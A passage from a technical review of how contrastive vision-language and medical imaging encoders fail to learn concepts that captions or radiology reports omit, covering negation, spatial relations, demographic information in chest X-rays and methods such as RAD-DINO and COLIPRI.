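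$$p \ln 2,$$

where $p$ is the share of wrong captions that contain the same words as the right one. If that is one in 10,000, the most a model can gain is about 0.00007. Reversing every pairing costs similarly little, so training hardly discourages it. Lo's loss compares the right caption with a single wrong one, so the figure does not apply directly to CLIP's large batches.

Researchers disagree about whether the design makes binding impossible. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises an argument by Kang and colleagues that one shared space cannot faithfully represent more than one of four things: basic descriptions, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations, and negation. Lo shows that some embeddings meet all the requirements at once for objects and their attributes, so any proof of impossibility needs a further assumption. In the 18 text encoders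 Lo measured, including SigLIP 2, the distance between a caption and its swapped version was only 25 to 35 per cent of the maximum that one of Lo's theorems allows. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained with swapped captions, came closest.

### Left and right

A model can also attach a position to the wrong object. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders for this error, including three versions of SigLIP 2. They took half the difference between the embeddings of each photograph and its mirror image, which keeps only what changes when left and right swap. On clean photographs of two household objects, a probe on this difference identified which object was on the left in 77 to 99 per cent of cases, but matching the photographs with captions stayed at chance for all ten encoders.

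Bad caption wording might explain that result, so the researchers searched a million captions for a pair that worked. They found one for only one of the ten encoders, which then scored about 68 per cent. For these photographs, the image embedding contains the information, but ordinary captions do not retrieve it.

For other pictures, the problem lies in the image embedding itself. The researchers pasted two objects onto a plain background and changed only their arrangement. The image embedding recorded almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but in nine of the ten encoders it did not record which object was on which side. An encoder computes features for each small patch of the picture before combining them into one embedding, and these patch features still contained the full arrangement. Probes also could not read left and right from the embeddings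 of cluttered real photographs.

In a further experiment, stating positions in captions did not help CLIP models tell left from right, which counts against the omission of positions as the cause. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 models from scratch on 373,528 pictures and varied the share of captions that stated a true position, up to 100 per cent. Accuracy on left and right averaged 50.04 per cent and did not rise as that share increased. Even when every caption stated a position, the text embeddings of "left" and "right" had a similarity of 0.987.

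The researchers attribute this to people using the two words in nearly identical contexts, so contrastive training never requires the model to separate them. These models were small and were each trained on only 29 million examples, and other researchers have had some success with different data and tests. But the result shows that a high mention rate does not guarantee that a model learns the concept.

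### "No dog" read as "dog"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples. In one part, a model chooses among four captions that say what a picture includes, what it does not include, or both. On the VOC2007 photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the right caption said only what the picture included, but 3 per cent of the time when it said only what the picture did not include. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

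The explanation is the same as for CLIP's below-chance score on Kamath and colleagues' negation test. A model that ignores "not" gives a higher score to a caption that negates something the picture shows.

CLIP's trouble with negation may originate in its text encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrases about each object and plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The two groups overlapped in CLIP but were separate in an encoder trained only on text. Such a plot can hide small differences, however. *Not Just What's There* (2026) finds that CLIP places "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" close together but not at the same point. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) traces the processing of negation to particular parts of the text encoder. So the word "not" does change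 the embedding, but too little.

Alhamoud and colleagues attributed CLIP's trouble with negation to the lack of negation in training captions, so they generated about 70 million captions for pictures in CC12M, many of which mentioned absent objects. Fine-tuning CLIP on these captions clearly improved its multiple-choice accuracy on COCO, from 39.2 to 54.4 per cent, but the score was still poor. Accuracy on ordinary searches barely changed, from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent.

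Their control shows that search results can be a misleading test of negation. Fine-tuning on CC12M's original captions lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 34.7 per cent but raised success on searches containing a negation from 48.0 to 54.5 per cent, above the 51.9 per cent reached with the full set of generated captions. A search for "a beach with no people" can succeed because the model has become better at finding beaches. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, also object to judging these repairs by search results.

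*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder search test, COCO-Confusion. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", every candidate picture shows a car, and some also show a traffic light. The paper compares several fixes on the same small CLIP model. The last column is a ranking score out of 100.

| Version of CLIP | Multiple choice, COCO (%) | Multiple choice, VOC2007 (%) | COCO-Confusion |
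|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.4 | 27.2 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned on NegBench's captions | 54.4 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| NegationCLIP, fine-tuned on other negated captions | 35.9 | 44.2 | 72.9 |
| Negated concept removed from the text embedding | 70.0 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Separate penalty for the negated object | 79.5 | 92.1 | 82.8 |

In the table, unmodified CLIP scores 15 points lower on COCO than in Alhamoud and colleagues' paper, so gains are hard to compare between the two. The best repair in the table is Kim and colleagues' own, which involves no training. A grammar program picks out the negated noun, CLIP compares that noun with the picture, and the method subtracts a penalty if the object seems to be there. This works only because CLIP can already detect the traffic light. The image embedding is therefore adequate for these queries, and the problem is in turning a sentence with "no" into a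 single text embedding.

Kim and colleagues argue that contrastive training cannot teach a model to reject a negated object. Training pulls the text embedding of "a cat without a dog" towards pictures that contain no dog, whose value in the "dog" direction is zero. The text embedding's value in that direction therefore also ends up at zero, so a dog in a picture doesn't affect how well the picture matches the caption. Rejecting pictures with dogs would require a negative value. But their theorem covers only the half of the loss that pulls matching pairs together. The other half pushes the caption away from pictures of cats with dogs, which could make the value negative if such pictures were common enough in the batch. Kim and colleagues reply that a model trained on such examples learns a general response to negation instead of rejecting the particular object. That is a claim about what training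 tends to produce, because a dot product allows negative values.

Newer models still have this problem. When Kim and colleagues gave a large SigLIP 2 model the query about the car, all five of its top results showed traffic lights. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 chatbots on 7,379 questions and found that negating the question substantially reduced accuracy. As model size increased, accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose, possibly because medium-sized models recognise objects well enough to be consistently misled, and only larger ones also take account of "not".

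### Different things merged under one word

If captions label every Labrador and corgi "dog", a model may not learn to connect either breed with its name. Nguyen and colleagues studied how the level of detail in captions shapes CLIP's embeddings, using ImageNet pictures and WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They measured the share of unrelated concepts that lie as close to a category as its least typical members do.

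For images, an untrained CLIP encoder scored 28 per cent, about the same as raw pixels, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors (lower is better). Pictures of dogs resemble one another, but nothing in the spelling of "corgi" and "labrador" connects them. The untrained text encoder therefore scored far worse than the image encoder, and it caught up only through training on captions.

To explain how the structure passes from pictures to words, the researchers analysed a simplified model in which the image embeddings stay fixed and training adjusts only the text embeddings. Apart from random variation, the best text embedding $a_k$ for a concept $k$ points in the direction

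$$\mu_k - \xi_k\,\mu_{\text{all}},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of the concept's pictures, $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average of all pictures, and the number $\xi_k$ sets how much of the overall average training subtracts. If some captions say "labrador", some "corgi" and some "dog", the embedding of "dog" lands between the other two. The words then take on the arrangement of the pictures, provided that the subtraction and the random variation are small.

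For text embeddings to reflect a hierarchy of concepts, captions must use words from every level, and each general word must cover its kinds evenly. If people write "corgi" for corgis but "dog" for labradors, the embedding of "dog" drifts towards labradors. Occasional random omissions do less harm because they mainly reduce the number of examples to average. In an artificial hierarchy, the error measure for the text embeddings reached zero when general words accompanied the right pictures. Shuffling those pairings without changing how often each word appeared raised the error substantially, so word frequency alone does not produce the hierarchical structure.

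Names that no caption uses end up with identical embeddings in this model. Training never moves "labrador" or "corgi" towards any picture, and it moves both names away from all the pictures in the same way. The model cannot learn the difference between the breeds from captions that use only the word "dog", however clearly the image embeddings separate them.

Only the text embeddings can merge here, because the image embeddings are fixed. In CLIP, both encoders learn, so the image embeddings of the two breeds could also move closer together. A real text encoder builds a name's embedding from pieces of words, so it might place "labrador retriever" near other retrievers even if no caption contained the full name. This makes exact merging unlikely. Some breeds are hard to tell apart in photographs. A probe trained on labelled pictures of the breeds could help separate these explanations.

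## Radiology reports as supervision

Radiologists write a report for nearly every hospital scan, so medical images come paired with expert text. These reports are more careful than web captions, but a radiologist writes each one to answer a doctor's question about one patient and leaves out whatever doesn't help answer it. Hospital records also contain facts that reports omit, such as the patient's age and sex. Researchers can use those records to test whether a model has learned something its training text did not mention.

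### What a chest X-ray report leaves out and adds

A chest X-ray report usually has a Findings section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an Impression, which summarises the main points. Healthy X-rays get little text. In *Exploring Scalable Medical Image Encoders Beyond Text Supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) note that reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, often describe a healthy X-ray with the phrase "No cardiopulmonary process". The same phrase can describe two healthy people who differ in age, sex and build. Contrastive training pulls both X-rays towards the same text embedding, which encourages the encoder to ignore those differences.

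Reports do not routinely state the patient's sex, age or weight, which the doctor who ordered the scan can find in the records. Radiologists may also leave out conditions that have not changed, such as an enlarged heart in an intensive care patient who has repeated X-rays.

Web captions hardly ever contain negations, but radiology reports commonly do. A doctor who suspects a collapsed lung wants to be told if there isn't one, so radiologists normally write "no pneumothorax" when that is the case. But according to Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language–image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, reports on CT scans often leave out absent abnormalities, except for those that may have prompted the scan. If a report does not mention a disease, the patient may not have it, or the radiologist may have thought it old or unimportant.

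Reports also contain information that the image cannot show. "Decreased pulmonary edema" means that there is less fluid in the lungs than on an earlier scan, and a model given only one X-ray cannot detect a decrease. BioViL-T, a model trained on X-rays and reports, therefore also takes the previous X-ray as input. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) instead removes references to earlier scans from the reports before training. A similar mismatch arises when a patient has X-rays from the front and the side, because one report covers both and many of its findings are hard to see from the side.

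### How often reports and images disagree

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) measured the mismatch on 500 chest X-ray studies from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Five radiologists looked only at the images and decided by majority vote which of 14 conditions each study showed. A radiologist who saw no images read the Impression section of each report and recorded which of the conditions it mentioned.

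The table gives agreement for some of the conditions as an F1 score. The score is 1 if the reports name a condition in exactly the cases where the images show it, and it falls with both omissions and extra mentions. The lower figure comes from counting every uncertain statement as wrong, and the higher one from counting every uncertain statement as right.

| Condition | Images that show it | Agreement (F1) |
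|---|---|---|
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 261 | 0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 104 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 78 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Partly collapsed lung | 153 | 0.23–0.60 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Nothing abnormal | 62 | 0.38 |

The label from the report was negative for 101 of the 151 enlarged hearts, so the reports mentioned only about a third of them, although the condition is serious and all the writers were experts. One report, on a patient in intensive care, discussed only a shadow at the base of the left lung.

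Reports also mentioned fluid around the lungs in 65 cases, and fluid in the lungs in 49, where radiologists who saw only the image found none. Many of these reports contained phrases such as "trace residual" or "nearly resolved", which the writers based partly on earlier scans.

Some of the disagreement comes from the study's rules, which required the radiologist who labelled reports to leave a general condition blank after marking a more specific one. That probably explains much of the very poor agreement (0.09–0.21) on enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), a condition the table leaves out. An Impression may also omit something that the Findings section mentions, so full reports would probably mention enlarged hearts more often.

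A report can still contain clues about conditions it doesn't name, just as named properties helped to predict omitted ones in the earlier experiments. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to read an Impression and predict the conditions that an image-based model had found in the X-ray. Its predictions agreed with the image labels better than the radiologists' readings of the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1.

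Many benchmarks for medical models also take their labels from radiology reports, usually with a program that searches for disease names. A model that detects an enlarged heart loses marks if the radiologist did not mention it. This gives report-trained models an advantage, and the benchmarks cannot reveal everything those models miss.

### RAD-DINO: an encoder trained without reports

Pérez-García and colleagues built RAD-DINO to test whether an X-ray encoder needs reports. They started with DINOv2, an image-only encoder for ordinary photographs, and continued its training on 838,000 chest X-rays without text. The encoder learned to predict the features of hidden patches and to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same X-ray.

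They compared it with three contrastive models. BioViL-T and CheXzero learned from MIMIC-CXR's X-rays and reports, while BiomedCLIP learned from 15 million captioned figures in medical articles, of which 222,000 contained X-rays. A fourth model, MRM, also learned from MIMIC-CXR, but by filling in hidden parts of both the X-ray and the report.

The researchers froze each encoder and trained linear probes on 1,500 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection that radiologists labelled. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a probe scores high only if the X-rays it ranks highest show the condition. The average covers seven conditions, two of which the table omits. One row shows a version of RAD-DINO that started from random weights instead of DINOv2's.

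| Encoder | Fibrosis | Tuberculosis | Fluid around lungs | Enlarged heart | Enlarged aorta | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 30.5 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 22.3 | 32.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 32.0 | 36.3 | 54.1 | 58.5 | 36.2 | 35.9 |
| CheXzero | 33.1 | 33.5 | 60.2 | 74.4 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| MRM | 47.1 | 59.3 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 47.7 | 51.3 |
| RAD-DINO, random start | 39.7 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 41.1 | 45.9 |
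| RAD-DINO | 59.4 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 44.6 | 52.8 |

RAD-DINO's largest leads are on fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) and tuberculosis, each of which fewer than 1 per cent of MIMIC-CXR's reports mention. These leads could be a direct effect of the missing words, or the diseases may have been rare among the intensive-care patients. If they were rare, the X-rays would lack examples too, and the problem would be low concept frequency rather than a low mention rate. RAD-DINO also had X-rays from outpatient clinics, where such diseases are more common. Its starting weights mattered too, since its scores on the two diseases fell by about 20 points each without them.

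The exceptions are the enlarged heart and the enlarged aorta, on which MRM did best. CheXzero also beat RAD-DINO on the heart, but not on the aorta. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that reports describe these structures well because they are large and have clear borders. That explanation fits poorly with CheXpert, where the reader working from the reports did not label 101 enlarged hearts. Both findings could hold if reports mention a common condition often enough in total for a model to learn it, even though many individual reports omit it. The findings also come from different hospitals, which may mention the condition at different rates.

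The researchers found an even larger gap on chest tubes, which drain air or fluid from around the lungs. In a collection from New Zealand, a probe on RAD-DINO scored 90.8, compared with 58.2 for MRM and at most 46.4 for the contrastive models. Reports that omit chest tubes are unlikely to explain the gap, because medical devices had the best agreement between reports and images in Jain and colleagues' study. A chest tube is thin, and a model can match an X-ray with the words "chest tube" without learning exactly where the tube runs.

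A further experiment supports that explanation. The researchers trained a version of RAD-DINO without hidden patches and used simple decoders to outline the tubes. On a scale where 100 means perfect overlap, RAD-DINO scored 63.0 and the version without hidden patches scored 41.3, below CheXzero (47.7) and BioViL-T (48.1). Leaving out the reports was therefore not enough to make an encoder good at fine detail, because it also needed a training objective that rewarded detail.

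### Age, sex and weight in X-rays with "no findings"

Pérez-García and colleagues ran the most direct test of omission, using 60,100 MIMIC-CXR X-rays whose reports noted "no findings". They linked the X-rays to the patients' records and trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings. They divided age, weight and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) into five ranges each. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

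| Encoder | Sex | Age | Weight | BMI | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 75.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 64.8 |
| BiomedCLIP | 86.0 | 56.5 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| RAD-DINO | 99.6 | 72.3 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 76.9 |

A linear probe can predict the patient's sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings, so the information is in the X-rays. The other encoders preserve less of it in a form that a linear probe can read, but their probes still do better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The ethnicity figures are less impressive than they look, because about 61 per cent of MIMIC-CXR's X-rays come from white patients. A classifier that always answered "white" would probably do nearly as well as the probes on BioViL-T and BiomedCLIP.

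The choice of X-rays makes this a hard test for encoders trained on reports. When reports of healthy X-rays are all much the same, nothing in them distinguishes a young woman from an old man. The findings named in reports on patients with diseases would give some clues about age, because many diseases are more common in older people.

The result only partly fits the earlier theorem, which predicts that a model completely loses properties that captions never name. BiomedCLIP was also trained on figure captions rather than hospital reports, and some of those captions may describe the patient.

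### Other differences between the encoders

RAD-DINO differs from competing models in more than its lack of text. It takes images of 518 by 518 pixels, whereas CheXzero and BiomedCLIP take 224 by 224. It was trained on more X-rays than any of the models trained on MIMIC-CXR, and it started from an encoder already trained on 142 million photographs. Pérez-García and colleagues tested several of these factors separately.

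Training RAD-DINO at lower resolutions hardly changed its scores on large findings such as an enlarged heart. Its scores on chest tubes and collapsed lungs fell, but even at 224 pixels it did better than the contrastive models. Resolution therefore explains only part of the gap on small details.

The RAD-DINO study trained a control version of the model on the same 197,000 MIMIC-CXR images as BioViL-T. It then attached a language model to each frozen encoder, trained it to write reports, and checked which of 14 findings the reports got right. The control scored 31.5 out of 100, compared with 28.4 for BioViL-T and 31.9 for the full RAD-DINO. Trained on a similar number of images but no reports, RAD-DINO also did about as well as MRM on the VinDr-CXR probes.

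The control makes it unlikely that RAD-DINO won only because it had more X-rays. But RAD-DINO still had a different network from BioViL-T, with about three times as many parameters. The researchers did not use the control in the demographic test. They argue that resolution and data should matter less there because age and sex affect large features such as bones and the layer of fat, but they did not test this.

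### Later comparisons

*When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?* (Bergström, Yue and Johansson, 2025) compared seven existing encoders on tasks that differed in how much the reports reveal about the answer. At one extreme, the task was to identify one of five conditions, with labels taken from the reports. GLoRIA and BioViL-T, two contrastive models trained on reports, did particularly well with few labelled examples, but RAD-DINO overtook them at around 1,000.

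At the other extreme, the task was to predict the patient's age, which reports rarely discuss. GLoRIA and BioViL-T dropped well down the ranking, and the best encoders were RAD-DINO, MRM and another image-only model. Even C2L, an older image-only encoder that was weak on diagnosis, beat BioViL-T on age. C2L has a smaller network and takes smaller images, so network size and image size cannot explain its result.

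MRM predicted age well even though it learned from reports. The researchers attribute this to its training, which also required it to reconstruct hidden parts of the X-ray and did not force image and report embeddings to match. The harm therefore seems to come less from using reports than from using them as the only supervision.

For predictions about the future, such as whether a patient would leave hospital within three days, the ranking varied from task to task. Reports also helped at a later stage, when the researchers trained a "teacher" classifier that took both the X-ray and the report as input, then trained an image-only classifier to imitate its predictions. In some settings this improved accuracy more than changing the encoder did.

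*RadJEPA* (Khan, Husain et al., 2026) trained an encoder on about 840,000 X-rays without text by predicting the embeddings of hidden regions. A language model wrote reports at least as well with this encoder as with any of the other image-only or report-trained encoders tested. Comparisons restricted to MIMIC-CXR are evidence that the training objective itself helped, but the researchers caution that their wider comparisons also reflect differences in data, model size and resolution.

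Developers already use encoders trained only on images in systems that write reports. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a system that follows patients over several scans and uses a version of RAD-DINO as its frozen encoder. The language model learns from reports, but the image encoder does not. An encoder trained this way cannot match images with words by itself, so unlike CheXzero it cannot do zero-shot classification.

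### What a report-trained model still encodes

Models trained on radiology reports do represent sex, age and race. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) froze CheXzero, trained linear probes on its features and tested them on 480 MIMIC-CXR X-rays with equal numbers of patients from each group. It measured success by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

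The AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists who looked at the same X-rays did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model because the probes learned from labelled examples, while radiologists have little reason to practise guessing a patient's race from an X-ray.

It is not clear what the probes detected. Pérez-García and colleagues cite earlier research in which predictions of ethnicity became almost random once the researchers accounted for other patient characteristics, such as age and sex. Yang and colleagues balanced their test across age, sex and race, so a probe that relied only on age and sex should have scored about 0.5 on race. Other differences between the groups could still have helped the probes predict race.

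These results are compatible with the RAD-DINO study because the two studies made different comparisons. Pérez-García and colleagues compared encoders and found less demographic information in the report-trained ones. Yang and colleagues found a great deal of demographic information in one report-trained model when they compared it with chance and with human experts. A probe on RAD-DINO identifies sex 99.6 per cent of the time and a probe on BiomedCLIP 86 per cent of the time, so training on paired text may have reduced this information but did not erase it.

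### How leftover information can bias a diagnosis

Yang and colleagues also examined underdiagnosis, where a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. On 666 CheXpert X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate overall as three radiologists, but its underdiagnosis rate differed more between groups than theirs did. On MIMIC-CXR, it was more likely to misclassify a sick patient as healthy if the patient was female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points.

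The gaps were also large in PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. Of 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well, 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and 31 had a gap of more than 5 points between women and men. For one finding, a tube in the windpipe, the gap between the age groups was 100 points, but only 163 X-rays showed such a tube, so one of the groups may have had very few patients.

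A model could make such errors even if no report mentions age. Suppose it scores X-rays for an enlarged heart by giving 1 point if the heart is enlarged, then adding 0.6 if the patient looks old or subtracting 0.6 if the patient looks young. It could learn this weighting because reports mention enlarged hearts more often for older patients.

| Patient | Heart enlarged | Heart normal |
|---|---|---|
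| Older | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Younger | 0.4 | −0.6 |

No single threshold works for every patient. A threshold of 0.5 misses the younger patient's enlarged heart and wrongly flags the older patient's normal one. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the younger patient would still flag the older one.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of encoding could explain the gaps they found, but a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information in its diagnoses. The groups may also differ in how severe or visible their diseases are. The disease labels in MIMIC-CXR are a further problem because they come from reports, and radiologists may not mention the same things for every group.

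The RAD-DINO study provides weak evidence against a simple link between how well an encoder's embeddings predict ethnicity and how unevenly it performs across ethnic groups. RAD-DINO's embeddings predicted ethnicity better than those of BioViL-T and BiomedCLIP. But when the researchers used the three encoders to outline lungs or write reports, the gap between the average score and the score for the worst-served ethnic group was similar for all three. In report writing, the gap was slightly larger for RAD-DINO, at 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 for BioViL-T and 6.5 for BiomedCLIP. The comparison is limited because neither task measures missed diagnoses.

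### Removing statements that the images cannot support

The mismatch between reports and saved images is especially large in ultrasound, because the person doing the scan watches a moving picture and saves only a few frames. The report may correctly describe things that no saved frame shows. A model that learns to reproduce such a report learns to add plausible statements that the images don't support.

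In *Beyond Report Imitation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split ultrasound reports into single claims. Two AI models judged whether a pair of saved images supported each claim, and a third settled disagreements. To check the method, a radiologist judged 301 claims without seeing the models' answers. She or he found that the images did not support 25.2 per cent of the assessable claims, and agreed with the models' verdicts 78.9 per cent of the time.

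The researchers then trained the same starting model on different versions of the text. Their clinical score penalises omissions, errors and unsupported additions, and 100 is best.

| Training text | Clinical score |
|---|---|
| Original reports | 61.3 |
| Reports with only supported claims | 63.0 |
| Supported claims and questions about which image shows what | 71.4 |
| The same, then comparisons of good and bad reports | 74.2 |

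Removing unsupported claims helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from adding questions that could not be answered from the original reports, such as which of the two images showed a particular finding. The score somewhat favours the new methods because the researchers filtered the reference reports the same way as the training data. Blind ratings of 30 cases are more independent, though only one radiologist did them. The final system, CAMEO, averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the model trained on the original reports.

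### Getting more from what reports say

Another approach extracts clearer supervision from the same reports. *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each disease as present, absent or uncertain from CT reports, then trained the image and text encoders on these labels before and during contrastive training. On CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans, contrastive training alone gave a zero-shot AUC of 80.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Labels for the image encoder added 3.2 points, labels for the text encoder added 0.6, and labels during contrastive training added 0.4, for a total of 84.8.

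A radiologist checked 565 labels from a similar set and found only three clear false positives. This method makes better use of the concepts named in reports, but labels extracted from a report cannot add a disease that its writer did not mention.

The researchers also found that reporting standards differ between hospitals. When Chinese radiologists reread CT-RATE scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach moves up into the chest, they considered only 33.9 per cent worth reporting as hiatal hernia by local standards. Mention rates therefore depend on local custom as well as on the disease. Retraining the model on one hospital's data raised its average AUC there from 70.5 to 82.1.

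Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *RadPRISM*, addressed a different weakness. In ordinary contrastive training, a whole report becomes one embedding, and a brief remark about a fracture has little influence on it. They used a language model to divide 203,602 German reports into passages about 19 concepts, such as the heart, fractures and pacemakers. Their model produces a separate image vector for each concept and matches it only with passages about that concept. The overall loss is the average of 19 contrastive losses:

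$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$$

A report that does not mention concept $k$ does not contribute to the loss $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$. Zero-shot AUC on the hospital's own X-rays rose from 0.717 to 0.868. Both versions used the same reports and the same frozen encoders, so the gain came from how the researchers used the text. The image encoder was a version of RAD-DINO, so it probably already captured much of the information, and the new training made that information easier to reach with words.

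Some of the lowest scores were for concepts that reports rarely describe, which fits the earlier findings on frequency. Among the lung diseases, fibrosis had no text about it in 95.1 per cent of training cases and emphysema had none in 91.5 per cent. Their AUCs were 0.794 and 0.790, compared with 0.992 for pacemakers. But fractures scored lowest, at 0.759, which the researchers think is because the cracks are too fine for the image resolution. Radiologists also disagreed about which passages described fibrosis, so rarity is not the only possible cause of its low score.

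A model can also score well on a concept for the wrong reason. On X-rays from Stanford, the model detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.973, but the part of the image it relied on most was in the right place only 10 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it used other clues, such as the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

### When silence counts as "absent"

Drexel and colleagues added sentences of their own to provide more text on rarely mentioned concepts. If a report did not mention a device and the language model had marked it as absent, they could insert a sentence saying it was absent. They did the same for some diseases if the report covered more than 65 per cent of the others, because they assumed the radiologist had looked for the disease and found nothing.

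Wald and colleagues rely on a related assumption in COLIPRI, a family of encoders for chest CT. They take a positive finding from a report, add "No" in front of it, and train the model to prefer the original sentence for that scan. Where a report lists nothing abnormal for a part of the body, they take findings about that part from other patients' reports and train the model to prefer the version with "No". This teaches the model the difference between a finding and its negation, which ordinary CLIP models handle badly. The training raised zero-shot AUC from 74.1 to 81.7 with short prompts such as "no" followed by a disease.

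Both methods assume that a finding is absent if the report doesn't mention it, which is reasonable for a pacemaker but riskier for a condition that radiologists stop mentioning once it is known. In Jain and colleagues' data, the same assumption would have wrongly labelled many enlarged hearts as normal. Drexel and colleagues limited the number of sentences they added, but they also treated some missing disease labels as negative in their own tests, so those tests would not expose every such mistake.

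### Adding a signal from the images

COLIPRI also combines reports with training on images alone, which makes it possible to compare their contributions. Wald and colleagues started with contrastive training and the paired sentences, then added report writing, reconstruction of hidden parts of the scan, or both. The table gives AUCs on CT-RATE on a 0–100 scale. The last column gives how often the model, given a report, ranked the matching scan first among 1,493.

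| Training | Probe | Zero-shot | Right scan first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 82.7 | – | – |
| Contrastive | 82.6 | 76.3 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive + report writing | 83.5 | 76.4 | 7.2 |
| Contrastive + reconstruction | 86.2 | 80.5 | 14.5 |
| All three | 86.1 | 79.8 | 15.3 |

Training the model to write reports improved classification only slightly, but training it to reconstruct scans improved every measure, including how well it matched scans with text. The reconstruction training also used extra scans without reports, some at higher resolution, and started from an encoder already trained on that task, so the gain does not come from the reconstruction objective alone.

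The first two rows count against the stronger claim that medical encoders do not need text. Reconstruction alone and contrastive training scored almost the same on the probe, and the combination beat both by more than 3 points. The best probe score was still well above the best zero-shot score, so even the improved encoders contain information about diseases that the disease names do not retrieve.

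## Ways to supply the missing concepts

Developers of general models can supply missing concepts by rewriting captions, training encoders on photographs without text, or adding new words to a model's vocabulary, whereas hospitals cannot easily change what radiologists write. Rewritten captions add only what the new writer mentions. Training on images alone can capture details that nobody describes, but it doesn't link them to words. Adding a word can give a concept a name if the model can already represent the concept and someone has examples to teach the word with.

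### Captions compared with images alone

To isolate the effect of captions, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method that uses almost the same contrastive loss. CLIP learns to match each photograph with its caption, while SimCLR learns to match it with an altered copy, such as a cropped, recoloured or blurred version. The researchers gave both methods the same image network, photographs and alterations, then trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings for 12 recognition tests.

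In this setup, captions and altered copies both define what two views of a scene have in common. A grey copy trains the encoder to ignore colour, while a caption without a colour word simply does not train it to represent colour.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Conceptual Captions is a filtered web collection, and BLIP wrote the machine captions.

| Training pictures | Images only | One original caption | One machine caption | Five machine captions |
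|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 | – | – |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| YFCC (Flickr), 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| YFCC (Flickr), 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.8 | – |

COCO's annotators wrote captions according to instructions, and these captions helped the encoder slightly. Flickr users wrote titles for people who could already see the photograph, and training on 100,000 pictures with these titles produced a far worse encoder than training without text. Captions made the encoder worse when there were fewer than about 50,000 pictures for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC. SimCLR gained little from extra pictures, so the researchers suggested that a caption can be worth more than any number of images.

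Another experiment separated the effect of leaving objects out of captions from the effect of naming them inconsistently. The researchers generated captions from COCO's object labels. The captions named either every object or a random selection, and used either one fixed term for each kind of object or random synonyms. They trained some models on five different captions of each picture.

| Generated captions | One per picture | Five per picture |
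|---|---|---|
| Every object, fixed terms | 59.2 | – |
| Random selection, fixed terms | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Random selection, random synonyms | 56.6 | 58.9 |

Omission lowered the score by 1.5 points, and inconsistent naming lowered it by another 1.1. Using five captions per picture recovered almost all of the loss, probably because an object missing from one caption often appeared in another. But these omissions were random. If every writer leaves out the same thing, as people usually do with absent objects, extra captions don't supply it. Five human captions per picture gave 61.3 per cent, so people also mentioned useful things that the object labels did not cover.

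### What machine captions add

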